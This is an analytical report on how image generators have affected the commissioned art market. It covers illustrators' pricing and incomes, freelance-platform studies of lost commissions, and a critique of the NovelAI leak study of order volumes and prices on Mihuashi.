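# Image Generators and Commercial Art: Effects on Illustrators and Concept Artists, and Whether Consumers Gain from Lower Costs

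## How commercial art is bought and paid for, and what image generators changed

Commercial art is pictures made for a client. A publisher needs a cover for a novel, a brewery needs a label, and a game studio needs to decide what its villain looks like before a team starts building him. Until 2022, clients could pay an artist for a new picture or a picture library for an existing one. Image generators added another option. This software produces a picture from a written description or a reference picture, and at the end of 2026 each picture costs a few cents.

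Illustrators and concept artists sell much of the work this report covers. Illustrators make pictures that the public sees, such as book covers, magazine drawings, packaging and advertisements. Concept artists make pictures early in the production of a game or film to settle how characters, places and objects will look. Modellers, animators and set builders work from this concept art, which the audience seldom sees. A commission is an order for a new picture made to a client's brief.

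The image buyer is whoever pays for the picture, whether a publisher, a studio, an advertiser or a private person. The final consumer is whoever buys the novel, the beer or the game. Sometimes they are the same person, as when someone commissions a portrait of their dog, but usually they are not, and the image buyer's savings may not reach anyone else. If a publisher gets a cover for £50 where it used to pay £700, the reader gains only if the novel gets cheaper or better. The publisher pays for the cover once, however many copies it sells.

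### How artists charge

Clients pay for most commissions by the piece. After reading the brief, the artist quotes a fee that covers sketches, an agreed number of revisions and the finished picture, and bears the risk if the job runs long. A day rate moves that risk to the client and suits work whose results nobody can specify in advance, such as two weeks of exploratory concept art or live drawing at an event.

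The price of a licence depends on how the picture will be used rather than on the labour. The artist keeps the copyright and sells permission to use the picture in certain media, in certain countries, for a certain time. The same drawing can therefore cost little for one issue of a British magazine and many times more on packaging sold worldwide for five years. A client who wants no limits can buy the copyright outright, at a much higher price.

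Game and film studios also employ concept artists on salary, and normally own the artists' work. At the cheap end of the market, stock libraries charge buyers a subscription to download ready-made pictures and pay the artist a small royalty for each download. Buyers don't get exclusive use, so a competitor can license the same picture.

*Illustrator pricing in 2026*, a survey by the online magazine Creative Boom, asked 403 illustrators, 146 of them in the UK, what they charge. The typical British day rate was £350, in London as elsewhere, and the middle half of answers fell between £280 and £450. This is a rough guide, because the figure comes from only 90 people who chose to answer. Of the 342 illustrators who explained how they charge, only 41 charge by the day, while 174 quote a project fee, 96 mix methods and 31 price mainly on licensing.

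Several respondents said they avoid day rates because working faster means earning less per picture. An illustrator who has spent thirty years getting fast earns less for each one than a slow beginner. After time, licensing causes the most friction with clients. Of the more than 320 respondents who wrote what they wished clients understood, just over a fifth mentioned licensing, usage or copyright. One said that selling full copyright roughly triples the fee, but that she often gives in and charges much less.

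Part of what a large advertiser pays an illustrator depends on how much the picture is worth to the advertiser, regardless of how long it took to draw. A generated picture costs the same few cents whether it appears on a jumble sale flyer or across a global campaign, so the clients with the widest uses have the most to save per picture, and often the most to lose if something goes wrong with it.

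### Incomes before the tools

British visual artists were already poorly paid when image generators appeared. CREATe's *New Report* (2024) presents a survey of 1,451 of them by the University of Glasgow's copyright research centre, covering illustrators, photographers and fine artists. Those whose main occupation was visual art had a median self-employed income of £12,500 a year, compared with £23,795 for full-time work at the minimum wage. At the £350 day rate from Creative Boom's survey, £12,500 is about 36 paid days. This is only a rough estimate because the two surveys reached different people, but it fits what Creative Boom's respondents wrote about gaps between projects and jobs that overrun.

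After inflation, the £12,500 was 47.5 per cent below the equivalent figure for 2010. A large part of that fall very probably came before image generators, which were on the market for less than two of the thirteen years between the measurements. The two figures alone cannot show when the decline happened, because the later one, for 2023, falls after the first releases. But for generators to account for the whole drop, incomes would have had to hold steady for over a decade and then fall by almost half in less than two years. Amy Thomas and Arthur Ehlinger, who led the research, point instead to the pandemic and Brexit. Of the artists surveyed, 56.5 per cent reported that demand for their work had changed after Brexit, and nearly all of those said it had changed for the worse. Any study of what generators did to artists has to separate their effect from a decline already under way.

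### How the software works, and when it arrived

Most image generators of 2022 used a technique called diffusion. The developer collects many captioned pictures, adds random speckle to each one, and trains the software to remove it, using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure speckle and removes it in steps, guided by the user's description. It can do this even if no picture of the requested scene exists. Each random start gives a different picture, so the same request can produce different results.

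Newer tools are built on language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. OpenAI's *GPT Image 1* describes the company's 2025 model as a language model that takes in text and pictures and produces pictures. The main difference for users is in editing. They can upload a sketch or an earlier result, ask for a longer coat and a darker sky, and keep revising, whereas users in 2022 often had to reword the request and start over.

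Researchers who measure the effect of these tools need a date that separates before from after. They mostly choose one of the following.

| Date | Release | Access |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2, from OpenAI | Waiting list until September 2022 |
| July 2022 | Midjourney | Open to the public, by subscription after a trial |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI | Free to download, run and modify |
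| 3 October 2022 | NovelAI's image generator, from Anlatan | Subscription from $10 a month; specialised in anime and manga styles |
| 25 March 2025 | GPT-4o images, from OpenAI | Inside ChatGPT |

Four of the five releases fall within seven months, but the choice among them matters. A study that uses April 2022 as its dividing line counts as "after" a summer in which most image buyers could not yet use the tool. The right date also depends on the market. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studies Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists post anime-style work. It uses NovelAI's release as the dividing line because 359,701 posts on the site carried a NovelAI tag, compared with 11,617 for Midjourney and 10,577 for DALL-E. The count would surely be different on a site full of corporate logos.

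### What a picture costs at the end of 2026

Ordinary people mostly use image generators through a free account or a monthly subscription. Firms that build them into their own software pay per image, and those prices are the clearest measure of what a generated image costs.

Google released Nano Banana 2.1 on 6 October 2026. An image about a thousand pixels across costs 3.36 cents, down from 6.7 cents with the previous version (Blanco, 2026, *Nano Banana 2.1 de Google*). *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1* (Loupia, 2026) also reports that the price halved, and that the new version gives better control when retouching one part of a photograph. Nano Banana Pro, an older and more expensive Google model, cost 13.4 cents in mid-2026 (The Decoder, *Google launches Nano Banana 2 Lite for fast AI images*).

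OpenAI's newest image generator dates from 4 November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the company's products generate 4 billion pictures a week, and a low-quality picture can take as little as six seconds. OpenAI charges by the token, a small unit of output, and more detailed pictures use more tokens. Its price list, *Flagship models*, gives a rate of $30 per million tokens. Segmind, a reseller, measured the previous version and counted 200 tokens for a square picture at low quality, 443 at medium and 1,760 at high (*GPT Image 2.5 API*). If the new version uses as many, a picture costs about 0.6, 1.3 or 5.3 cents, compared with 1.1, 4.2 and 16.7 cents for the 2025 model.

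The best pictures have not become cheaper in the same way. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks models by asking people to choose between pairs of pictures. In its autumn 2026 ranking, the leader was OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 at its maximum setting, which costs 21 cents a picture. SpaceXAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0 ranked a few places lower and costs 6 cents, less than a third as much. On the usual formula for such scores, people would prefer the leader's picture to Grok's in about 56 pairings out of 100.

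### The cost of a picture somebody can use

These prices are per generated image, but buyers also pay for the images they reject. If one result in ten is good enough to keep, a 3-cent image really costs 30 cents, according to *How much does AI image generation cost per image in 2025*, from invideo, a company that sells video software. Marketing images and storyboards often take many rounds to get the composition, lighting and style right, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*. Google also plans for repeated attempts. Its pitch, as described in *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API*, is that a user can make one cheap still, or a hundred, and then turn the best into a video.

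Thirty cents is still tiny next to an illustrator's fee, but people's time adds much more to the cost. Suppose a small publisher would have paid an illustrator £700 for a cover. Instead, an employee generates a hundred images with Nano Banana 2.1 for under £3 and spends three hours rewording requests and choosing among the results, which costs £90 at £30 an hour. The best image shows a uniform from the wrong period and leaves no room for the title, so the publisher pays an illustrator £175 for half a day's repainting. The cover has cost about £268, a saving of a little over 60 per cent rather than the 99.9 per cent implied by the price list.

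In this invented example, the publisher would save about another pound if Google halved its price again, but £175 if the next model got the uniform right first time. A publisher who doesn't mind the wrong uniform can already skip the repainting. For most image buyers, then, the saving depends on how good the tools are and how fussy the buyer is, and hardly at all on the price per picture.

Somebody also has to clear the rights, which includes checking that the picture does not closely resemble a protected character or another artist's work. The law on training is unsettled, and Kim and colleagues cite a count of at least 40 pending court cases worldwide over generative AI and creators' rights. The US Copyright Office registers only what a human contributed to a work, so a publisher who prints a generated cover unaltered may be unable to stop a rival from copying it. That risk matters little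 for a short-lived social media picture but could be decisive for the hero of a game series.

### Price elasticity

When pictures get cheaper, total spending on them can rise or fall, depending on how many more pictures people order. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each one per cent fall in price.

A magazine that buys 100 pictures a year at £100 each spends £10,000. Suppose the price drops by 10 per cent, to £90. If the magazine now buys 105 pictures, a rise of 5 per cent, the elasticity is 0.5 and its spending falls to £9,450. If it buys 120, the elasticity is 2 and its spending rises to £10,800. Spending rises after a price cut only if the elasticity is above about 1.

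An elasticity measured on a price change of 10 per cent is a poor guide to what happens when the price of pictures falls by 60 or 99 per cent, since buyers may find new uses for pictures or run out of places to put them. Even if a magazine spends more on pictures in total, its illustrators can earn less if the money goes to software firms and to the staff who operate the software.

### Difference-in-differences

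Much of the best evidence on image generators comes from difference-in-differences studies, which estimate an effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a similar, unaffected group.

Suppose that illustrators on a freelancing website averaged 20 jobs each in the year before image generators arrived and 14 in the year after. Over the same period, the site's furniture assemblers, whom no image generator can replace, went from 20 jobs to 18, perhaps because households were short of money. Illustrators would presumably have lost two jobs for the same reason, so the estimated effect of image generators is the other four of the six jobs they lost.

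The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the tools, jobs in both groups would have changed in parallel. If magazines were closing at the time, illustrators might have lost three jobs anyway, and the tools would account for three lost jobs, not four. What happened to British artists' incomes after 2010 makes this a serious concern. Researchers check the assumption by looking at earlier data. If jobs for illustrators and assemblers rose and fell together for two years before the release, the assumption is more believable, though nothing can prove what would have happened afterwards.

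"Parallel" can mean the same change in the number of jobs or the same percentage change. If the assemblers had gone from 10 jobs to 9, a researcher could assume that illustrators would also have lost one job without image generators, which makes the effect five jobs, or that they would have lost 10 per cent, which makes it four. Both assumptions are defensible, and a careful study states which it uses.

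The comparison group must also be unaffected by the tools, which is hard to arrange among artists. Kim and colleagues compared illustrators on Pixiv with comic artists on the same site. A comic needs the same character in the same clothes in every panel, and the generators of 2022 were bad at that. In November 2022 about 22 per cent of new illustration posts were AI-generated, against 4 per cent of comics. If the tools discouraged a few comic artists too, subtracting the change in their group makes the estimated effect on illustrators too small. The comparison would be weaker still for a study of 2026, because OpenAI and Google now both advertise improvements in keeping a character consistent from one picture to the next.

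## Substitution: fewer commissions after the tools arrived

Substitution occurs when a client uses a generated picture in place of one they would otherwise have paid an artist to make. An example is a café owner who prints a generated drawing on the menu instead of hiring a designer for $80. It isn't substitution if the designer uses the same software to try out five layouts and then sells the owner a finished menu, because the designer still got the commission.

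Artists can also lose income when a competitor works faster. Suppose four designers each sell four logos a month, and one of them learns to make a logo in a quarter of the time. She lowers her price and takes all sixteen orders. Clients still buy sixteen logos a month from people, so a count of orders would not show that the other three designers have lost their work.

Freelancers often face both clients who use AI to make their own images and rivals who use it to work faster. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) covers 30 platform freelancers in Bangladesh. Of the 11 in design and media, ten used generative AI and seven thought it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for freelancers. Mostafizur Rahman, a 25-year-old graphic designer and video editor, said that a logo used to take three to five days, that AI now makes one in 15 minutes at most, and that "many are losing their jobs". He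 may well be right, but his account doesn't distinguish work lost to clients who make their own logos from work lost to rivals who make them faster.

Substitution can also be partial. A publisher that pays an illustrator £175 to repaint part of a generated cover, instead of £700 for a whole one, still places a commission. Financial News' *Images Created by AI 'Not Great'* (2025) describes Lisa Karstens, a graphic designer in Spain who lost work to AI and then got some back when clients asked her to fix the sloppy parts of generated images. Researchers who only count jobs understate the loss because they treat such a repair as equal to an original illustration.

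### Why the evidence comes from freelance websites

Salaried jobs are a poor place to look for early effects. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* argues that employment contracts change slowly and bundle many tasks, so software that does one task rarely eliminates the job. On a freelance website, a client who finds another way to get a logo doesn't post the job, and the site records every job that clients do post.

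These sites serve the cheap end of the market, which limits the evidence. In the best-known study, based on data from the freelance site Upwork, the average freelancer asked for $27.50 an hour and earned about $230 a month on the site, and only 14 per cent lived in the United States. The data exclude, for example, a British illustrator who charges £350 a day and deals directly with magazines.

### Upwork: fewer jobs per freelancer

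Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, collected the public work histories of about 81,000 Upwork freelancers, each of whom worked in a single occupation. They compared freelancers who sold design, image editing and art with those in other occupations, excluding writing, editing and proofreading, which they studied separately as the work most exposed to ChatGPT. Their main period runs from January 2022 to April 2023, though their graphs for image work start in autumn 2021. They divided the data at April 2022, when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2.

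Relative to the comparison group, the image workers' monthly jobs fell by 2.1 per cent and their monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent. Their chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.4 percentage points. The gap widened over time.

The first two percentages are hard to interpret because about three-quarters of the freelancers started no job in an average month. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers used a formula that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers and like the number itself for very small ones. With so many zeros, the results can't be reliably converted into percentages. The change in the chance of working is easier to interpret. About 24 freelancers in 100 worked in an average month, so losing 1.4 of them is a drop of roughly 6 per cent, which is probably a better guide to the size of the effect than 2.1.

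The estimate also depends on the method. When Hui and colleagues matched image workers to comparison workers with similar histories, they got nearly the same result, with jobs down 1.9 per cent and earnings down 4.8 per cent. When they removed the adjustments for each freelancer's past record, jobs fell by 3.2 per cent, but the fall in earnings shrank to 2.2 per cent, which chance could easily explain. Comparing image workers with themselves a year earlier gave much larger falls of 4.3 per cent for jobs and 17 per cent for earnings. But that comparison has no unaffected group, so it also includes any general decline in freelance work between the two years.

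The choice of April 2022 probably makes the effect look smaller, because few clients could use an image generator before July. The sample also makes it look smaller, because it includes only people whose profiles were still visible in April 2023 and so omits illustrators who gave up and closed their accounts.

Jobs per freelancer can fall even when the number of commissions doesn't, if more freelancers are sharing the work. Knowledge at Wharton reports on a study of 312,143 freelancers in which total earnings and contracts held steady after ChatGPT's release while many newcomers joined. Existing freelancers sent 51 to 62 per cent fewer applications. If something similar happened in design, part of the 6 per cent fall is due to extra competition. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a fall in demand from a change in supply.

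### Skill and reputation gave no protection

Hui and colleagues compared freelancers on six measures of standing and found no sign that stronger image workers lost less than weaker ones. Stronger workers lost more when ranked by past earnings, the skill level their past jobs required, or their success rate on those jobs. There was no detectable difference by number of past jobs, Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, or hourly rate.

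The researchers' estimates imply that a freelancer who had earned $1,000 on the site lost about 3 per cent of jobs and 8 per cent of income, while one who had earned $10,000 lost about 5.5 per cent of jobs and 16 per cent of income. That difference is large, but much smaller than their text implies. They describe a further 1.1 per cent of jobs lost for each 1 per cent of extra past earnings, which can't be right because they measured past earnings on a roughly logarithmic scale. The figure is the extra loss for a freelancer with about 2.7 times the past earnings of another.

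Strong freelancers lost more work partly because they had more to lose. A beginner who gets one job a year has almost no work to lose, so any fall in demand shows up mainly among people who had steady work. Hui and colleagues offer other explanations. Strong freelancers may do different kinds of job, weaker ones may gain more from using the tools themselves, and strong freelancers charged more and didn't cut their prices much when a cheap alternative appeared.

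Newer data support the point about prices. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They used each person's profile, credentials, reputation and hourly rate to predict how many contracts that person would get, and measured how much each item contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, in the occupations most exposed to AI, the combined contribution of profile, credentials and reputation fell by about 7.8 per cent relative to an unexposed occupation, while the contribution of hourly rate rose by about 1.1 per cent. Clients also moved towards cheaper freelancers, and people with strong records lost some of their advantage in winning work.

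This evidence is at most suggestive for illustrators. Siddiq and Zhang scored occupations by how much of the work a language model can do and compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release, so they did not test image generators directly. They also took the freelancers' profiles and hourly rates from a single snapshot in March 2026. But if clients have begun to treat writers and programmers as more interchangeable, they have probably begun to treat logo designers the same way.

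### Job posts: a fall of 17 per cent, or much less

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied what clients asked for rather than what freelancers earned. They gathered about 1.4 million job posts from a large, unnamed freelance site, covering July 2021 to July 2023. They sorted the posts into categories by the skills clients listed and kept eight for the main analysis. Two of these, graphic design and 3D modelling, represented image work. They compared posts in these two categories with posts for data entry, audio services and video services, before and after 20 July 2022, around the time of Midjourney's public release.

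In a typical country and week, posts for the two image categories fell by about 29 per cent after July 2022, and posts for the three comparison categories fell by about 14 per cent. Image posts were therefore at 71 per cent of their earlier level and comparison posts at 86 per cent, which gives the main result, a relative fall of 17 per cent. The relative fall was 18.5 per cent for graphic design and 15.6 per cent for 3D modelling. When the researchers used only data up to ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the combined relative fall was about 13 per cent, so it seems to have grown with time.

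Demirci and colleagues say their other statistical methods give comparable results, which is a bit generous. A method designed for counts with many zeros estimated the fall at about 12 per cent. Another estimated it at about 10 per cent, only weakly distinguishable from zero, and found no significant fall in 3D modelling.

Their summary figures are more puzzling. Graphic design and 3D modelling together rose from 27.6 per cent of all posts before July 2022 to 30.2 per cent afterwards, while the three comparison categories rose from 12.2 to 13.5 per cent. By this measure, image jobs fell only about 1 per cent relative to the comparison jobs. The same calculation for writing jobs after ChatGPT gives a fall of about 29 per cent, very close to the 30 per cent the researchers report, so the method has some merit.

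The most likely reason for the discrepancy is weighting. The main analysis weights each country equally in each week, so a country with three design posts counts as much as one with three hundred. The 17 per cent figure therefore describes the typical country, and the total number of image jobs on the site may have fallen considerably less.

The abstract of the 2025 *Management Science* version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* describes the remaining automation-prone jobs as more complex and better paid. This finding has been applied too widely, because "automation-prone" in this study means writing, software and engineering. It doesn't show that clients are handing the easy pictures to software and paying illustrators more for the hard ones. In those fields, among employers who posted both before and after ChatGPT, maximum budgets rose by 5.7 per cent, bids per post by 8.6 per cent and the number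 of skills listed by about 2 per cent. The paper reports no such test for graphic design or 3D modelling.

### An appendix that found almost nothing

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, studied 1.6 million jobs that clients posted between September 2021 and August 2023, again on a large site that they don't name. Their paper is mainly about ChatGPT and covers image work in an appendix. They grouped jobs into narrow submarkets by the skills required, and compared submarkets for image work with those that have little to do with what language models can do.

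From July to November 2022, posts for image work fell by 0.2 per cent relative to the comparison group, with a margin of error of about 8 per cent either way. In a separate test comparing the periods before and after ChatGPT's release, posts fell by 5.4 per cent, with a plausible range from a 12 per cent fall to a 1 per cent rise. Neither result is statistically significant, nor are the changes in bids, payments or competition. Liu and colleagues suggest that the image generators of the time were not yet general or powerful enough to affect a wide range of jobs. With a similar method they found a 22.1 per cent fall in posts for work close to what ChatGPT does, so their approach can detect a large effect.

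The 5.4 per cent measures only the additional change from December 2022 onwards. The second test counts July to November 2022 as "before", although image generators were already on the market, so its baseline already includes any drop in commissions that autumn.

### Why the three studies disagree

| | Hui and colleagues | Demirci and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Jobs and income per freelancer | Job posts | Job posts, bids and payments |
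| Last month of data | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 |
| Start of "after" | April 2022 | July 2022 | July 2022, or December 2022 |
| Image work | Design, image editing, art | Graphic design, 3D modelling | Jobs that list an image-related skill |
| Compared with | Other occupations, without writing | Data entry, audio, video | Submarkets far from language models' abilities |
| Fall in image work | 2.1% in jobs, 5.2% in income | 17% in posts | 0.2%, or 5.4%; neither significant |

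*AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of online freelancing in Kenya, cites the contradiction between Hui and Liu as a sign that these effects are hard to measure in fine detail. The conflict between Demirci and Liu is sharper, since both counted job posts over nearly the same two years. They may have used the same site, because Demirci and colleagues found 2,712 skill tags in their data and Liu and colleagues found 2,719. If so, the difference in their results comes almost entirely from the researchers' choices.

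The estimates depend partly on the comparison group. Video was a growing share of the work on the site Demirci and colleagues studied, so other work looks worse by comparison. Data entry has the opposite effect if clients began using ChatGPT for some of it. Liu and colleagues compared against a much wider range of work, so one unusual category matters less. They also gave each narrow submarket equal weight, while Demirci and colleagues gave each country equal weight, so neither study gives a straightforward total for the whole site.

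Also, only about a quarter of posts on the site Demirci studied led to a client hiring someone. A client with a vague idea for a mascot and no real budget might well have posted a job in 2021 but played with Midjourney instead in 2023. That removes a post, but no artist loses a paid job. For this reason alone, one would expect posts to fall further than jobs.

All three studies define image work loosely. The ten most common skills in Demirci's graphic design category include illustration and logo design, but also HTML, PHP and WordPress, which are used to build websites. The 3D modelling category includes AutoCAD and Solidworks, which engineers and architects use for technical drawings. None of the studies reports a separate result for illustration or concept art.

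Most of these estimates are consistent with a fall of 5 to 12 per cent in freelance image work by the middle of 2023, and the market-wide shares suggest the fall could be smaller. These are all net figures, so they already account for any extra work that clients ordered from artists because pictures became cheaper.

### Other reasons for a fall

Clients may have been cutting budgets anyway. A comparison group corrects for this only if the cuts affected both groups equally, and image buyers had financial problems of their own. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* mentions the crisis in the games industry, which buys a great deal of art and 3D modelling. Start-ups, which need logos and websites, also had less money to spend as interest rates rose through 2022.

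The fall in 3D modelling posts was nearly as large as the one in graphic design, which adds to the doubt that image generators caused the decline. The generators of 2022 made only flat pictures. They could show an architect's client a living room, which may account for some of the lost posts, but they couldn't produce a file that a factory or builder could use. A slump that hit both fields seems a more likely explanation.

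Demirci and colleagues checked for false alarms by pretending that the tools had arrived in January 2022. They found a difference of only half a per cent between image work and the comparison group, which is good evidence that the two had been moving together before the real release. The check cannot rule out a slump that began in the same summer as the tools. For ChatGPT, they also found that job categories people searched for together with "ChatGPT" on Google lost more posts. A typical-sized difference in search interest (one standard deviation) went with about 8 per cent fewer posts. They have no equivalent evidence for image generators.

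Artists who lost jobs on Upwork might also have found clients through Instagram or a rival site, and Hui and colleagues would record only the loss. They cite earlier research that found that freelancers rarely work on several platforms at once and that online and offline hiring are not close substitutes. But that research predates image generators, and artists who are short of work have more reason than most to look elsewhere. Clients can also leave the site, for example by hiring a designer directly after a first job there. Either kind of move would bias the comparison only if it was more common in image work than in other occupations.

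The causal case is reasonable but not conclusive. The fall on Upwork began after the tools appeared, grew over time, and held up in most of the researchers' robustness checks. However, one careful study found no significant effect, and the largest estimate is sensitive to how its data are weighted.

### After 2023

The data in all three studies end by August 2023. At that time, a client who wanted the same mascot in twelve poses, or a label with correctly spelled words, usually still had to hire someone. Today's generators can do much of that work, so estimates from 2022 and 2023 are a poor guide to the present. The effect should now be larger, unless better tools also brought artists more orders.

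Newer evidence is consistent with that, although it covers freelance work of every kind. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from thousands of firms that manage their spending with software from Ramp. The share of these firms' spending that went to seven freelance marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, fell by nearly four-fifths, from 0.66 per cent at the end of 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. More than half of the firms that bought freelance work in the spring of 2022 bought none in the spring of 2025.

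Growth in the firms' marketplace spending turned negative only by the third quarter of 2024 and has stayed negative since. If image work followed the same course, the studies that stopped in 2023 ended before the largest losses began.

Stevens also estimated that, among the firms that relied most on freelancers, each dollar less spent on freelance marketplaces went with about 3 cents more spent on AI companies. In the next group down, the figure was about 30 cents. Taken literally, the first figure means that firms are replacing freelancers at a thirtieth of the cost, but it leaves out the cost of the employees who now write the prompts and check the results. It also leaves out spending on Google and Microsoft, whose AI products Stevens couldn't separate from their other sales, and on Midjourney, which wasn't included in the definition of AI companies.

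A large part of the fall may have nothing to do with AI. Stevens included only firms that were buying freelance work in the first half of 2022. Some had a single project, such as a new website, and would have stopped buying when it was finished. In any group of firms chosen because they are buying something, fewer will be buying it three years later. Comparing more and less reliant firms doesn't remove this problem, because the firms that spent the most also had the most spending to cut. Stevens also notes that the most reliant firms were already on a different path in late 2021, which is a warning sign for any difference-in-differences study.

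Siddiq and Zhang's data run even later, to March 2026. They found a shift away from reputation and towards price, which was largest near the end of the period. This finding concerns who gets the work, so it doesn't show how many commissions clients stopped placing. It does suggest that freelance markets were still changing more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

None of these newer results separates pictures from other work. Measuring how much the effect on illustrators has grown would require repeating the comparison of job posts on data from 2025 and 2026, with separate categories for illustration and concept art and a benchmark that AI hasn't affected. Finding that benchmark may be the hardest part, because AI tools now do much of the data entry, audio and video work that seemed a reasonable choice in 2022.

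## Market expansion: cheaper pictures and more orders

Cheaper pictures can also bring artists new orders, an effect called market expansion. Suppose a role-playing gamer wants a portrait of her character but won't pay £150 for it. If an artist who works faster with an image generator offers it for £60 and she accepts, the artist gains a commission without taking one from another artist.

But the artist's existing clients will also want to pay £60. If she has ten clients at £150, she earns £1,500. At £60 she needs 25 clients to earn the same, so the price cut raises her income only if it brings in more than fifteen new clients like the dwarf's owner.

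### How many more orders it takes

Total spending is the price times the number of orders. If the price falls by a fraction g and orders rise by a fraction h, spending becomes (1 − g)(1 + h) times what it was, which is an increase only if h is greater than g/(1 − g). For a small price cut, g/(1 − g) is almost the same as g, so the price elasticity of demand must be above one, meaning that orders rise by a larger percentage than the price falls.

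When the price of pictures falls, orders must rise by a larger percentage to keep total spending level, and the gap widens as the cut gets larger. A 10 per cent cut requires about 11 per cent more orders, a 50 per cent cut requires twice as many, and a 90 per cent cut requires ten times as many.

Economists often model large price changes by assuming that the elasticity, e, is the same at every price. Orders are then k × P^(−e), where P is the price and k a constant, and spending is k × P^(1 − e). If e is above one, spending keeps rising as the price falls. At an elasticity of 2, halving the price quadruples orders and doubles spending. At 0.5, halving the price raises orders by 41 per cent and cuts spending by 29 per cent.

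Prices can also fall without any artist working faster. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Sajjad Hossain, a Bangladeshi student who used to do graphic design, recalled an unwritten rule among his fellow freelancers that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars. Some now charge one, two or three. At two dollars, they have to sell two and a half times as many logos to earn the same amount. Hossain blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva. Another freelancer accepted a low offer from a client who justified it by saying, "I can do this with AI, too".

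### The NovelAI leak

The best evidence that orders can rise by enough comes from the theft of NovelAI's image generator, which hackers leaked in October 2022, the month it was released. Anyone who downloaded the model could make anime pictures at home in seconds for free. Researchers treated the leak as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one.

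The data cover 197,068 orders placed from January 2022 to February 2023 on Mihuashi, China's leading site for commissioned art. A client posts an order with a description and a price range, interested artists respond, and the client picks one and pays when the picture is done. The site keeps 5 per cent.

China suited the study because few Chinese buyers seem to have used an image generator before the leak. Regulations, language barriers and payment problems kept people from using foreign ones. The study also states, incorrectly, that China had no generator of its own. Baidu, which runs the country's main search engine, had released one by August 2022. The researchers cite Baidu's search data as evidence that the tools had not yet affected the market for commissioned art. The leak was also unexpected, so nobody could have changed their prices in advance.

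The researchers compared two of the site's thirteen categories. The affected category was tachie, full-body drawings of a standing character, which NovelAI's model drew best. The comparison category was wallpapers, which they thought the model was unlikely to draw well. They excluded most other categories because the leak had probably affected them in part.

The main result is therefore based on 126 observations, 63 weeks for each of two categories. If each category received the paper's average of 124 orders a week, the two together received about 15,600 orders, or 8 per cent of the total.

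Relative to wallpapers, the average tachie price fell by 646 yuan (about $92) after the leak, while weekly orders rose by 140 and weekly revenue by 56,674 yuan. The researchers put these changes at 64 per cent for price, 121 per cent for orders and 56 per cent for revenue. They conclude that buyers, artists and the site all gained, and advise artists to embrace the tools.

### Percentages that do not multiply

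Those three percentages can't all be right. If prices fell 64 per cent and orders rose 121 per cent, revenue would be 0.36 × 2.21, or 0.80, of its old level, a fall of about a fifth. Orders would have had to rise 178 per cent to keep revenue unchanged.

The figures do add up, though, since −0.643 plus 1.21 is 0.567. The regression table shows that they are logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. The researchers read changes in logarithms as percentages. This is close enough for small changes, since a logarithmic rise of 0.05 is a rise of 5.1 per cent, but a logarithmic rise of 1.21 means multiplying by 3.35.

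| | Change in logarithm | As the paper reports it | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | −0.643 | −64% | −47% |
| Orders | +1.21 | +121% | +235% |
| Total revenue | +0.567 | +56% | +76% |

The paper does not give the converted figures, but they multiply correctly. Prices at 0.526 times their earlier level and orders at 3.35 times theirs put revenue at 1.76 times its earlier level. Prices fell less than the researchers wrote, and orders rose far more. Dividing 1.21 by 0.643 gives an elasticity of about 1.9, well above one.

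But that is an elasticity only if nothing but the price changed, and something else probably changed too. The leak also gave people a free alternative to an artist, and it may have given others the idea of having their character drawn.

The revenue figures are also uncertain because the researchers use the bottom of each client's price range as the price, not the fee the client finally paid. The average range ran from 844 to 2,238 yuan, so the true fee could be much higher. Most orders were also never completed, with about 43 completed a week in each category compared with 124 posted. The result still holds among completed orders alone, where the converted figures are a 39 per cent fall in price, a 223 per cent rise in orders and a near doubling of revenue.

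### Who placed the new orders

Clients on Mihuashi order pictures either for personal use or with a commercial licence. In the researchers' graph of tachie orders, commercial prices, orders and revenue stay fairly steady through the leak, while personal orders become cheaper and far more numerous. They argue that the generators of the time, perhaps with an artist's touch-ups, were good enough for a fan's private picture but not for a commercial game, and that firms also had to consider copyright.

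Once converted to percentages, the regression gives a rise of 48 per cent in commercial orders and 34 per cent in commercial revenue relative to wallpapers, so commercial work does not look steady by this measure. A fall in wallpaper orders seems to explain this. The regression estimates 129 extra personal orders and 37 extra commercial orders a week, about 167 together, but only 140 extra tachie orders overall. Each estimate includes any fall in wallpaper orders, so adding the two counts that fall twice.

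The gap implies that after the leak, weekly wallpaper orders fell by roughly 26, while commercial tachie orders rose by only about 11 and personal ones by about 103. The researchers are right that personal orders drove the growth, but nearly a fifth of the measured gain of 140 comes from the decline in wallpaper orders. Subtracting that decline is correct if it had a cause that affected the whole site, but it exaggerates the expansion if people had begun generating their own wallpapers.

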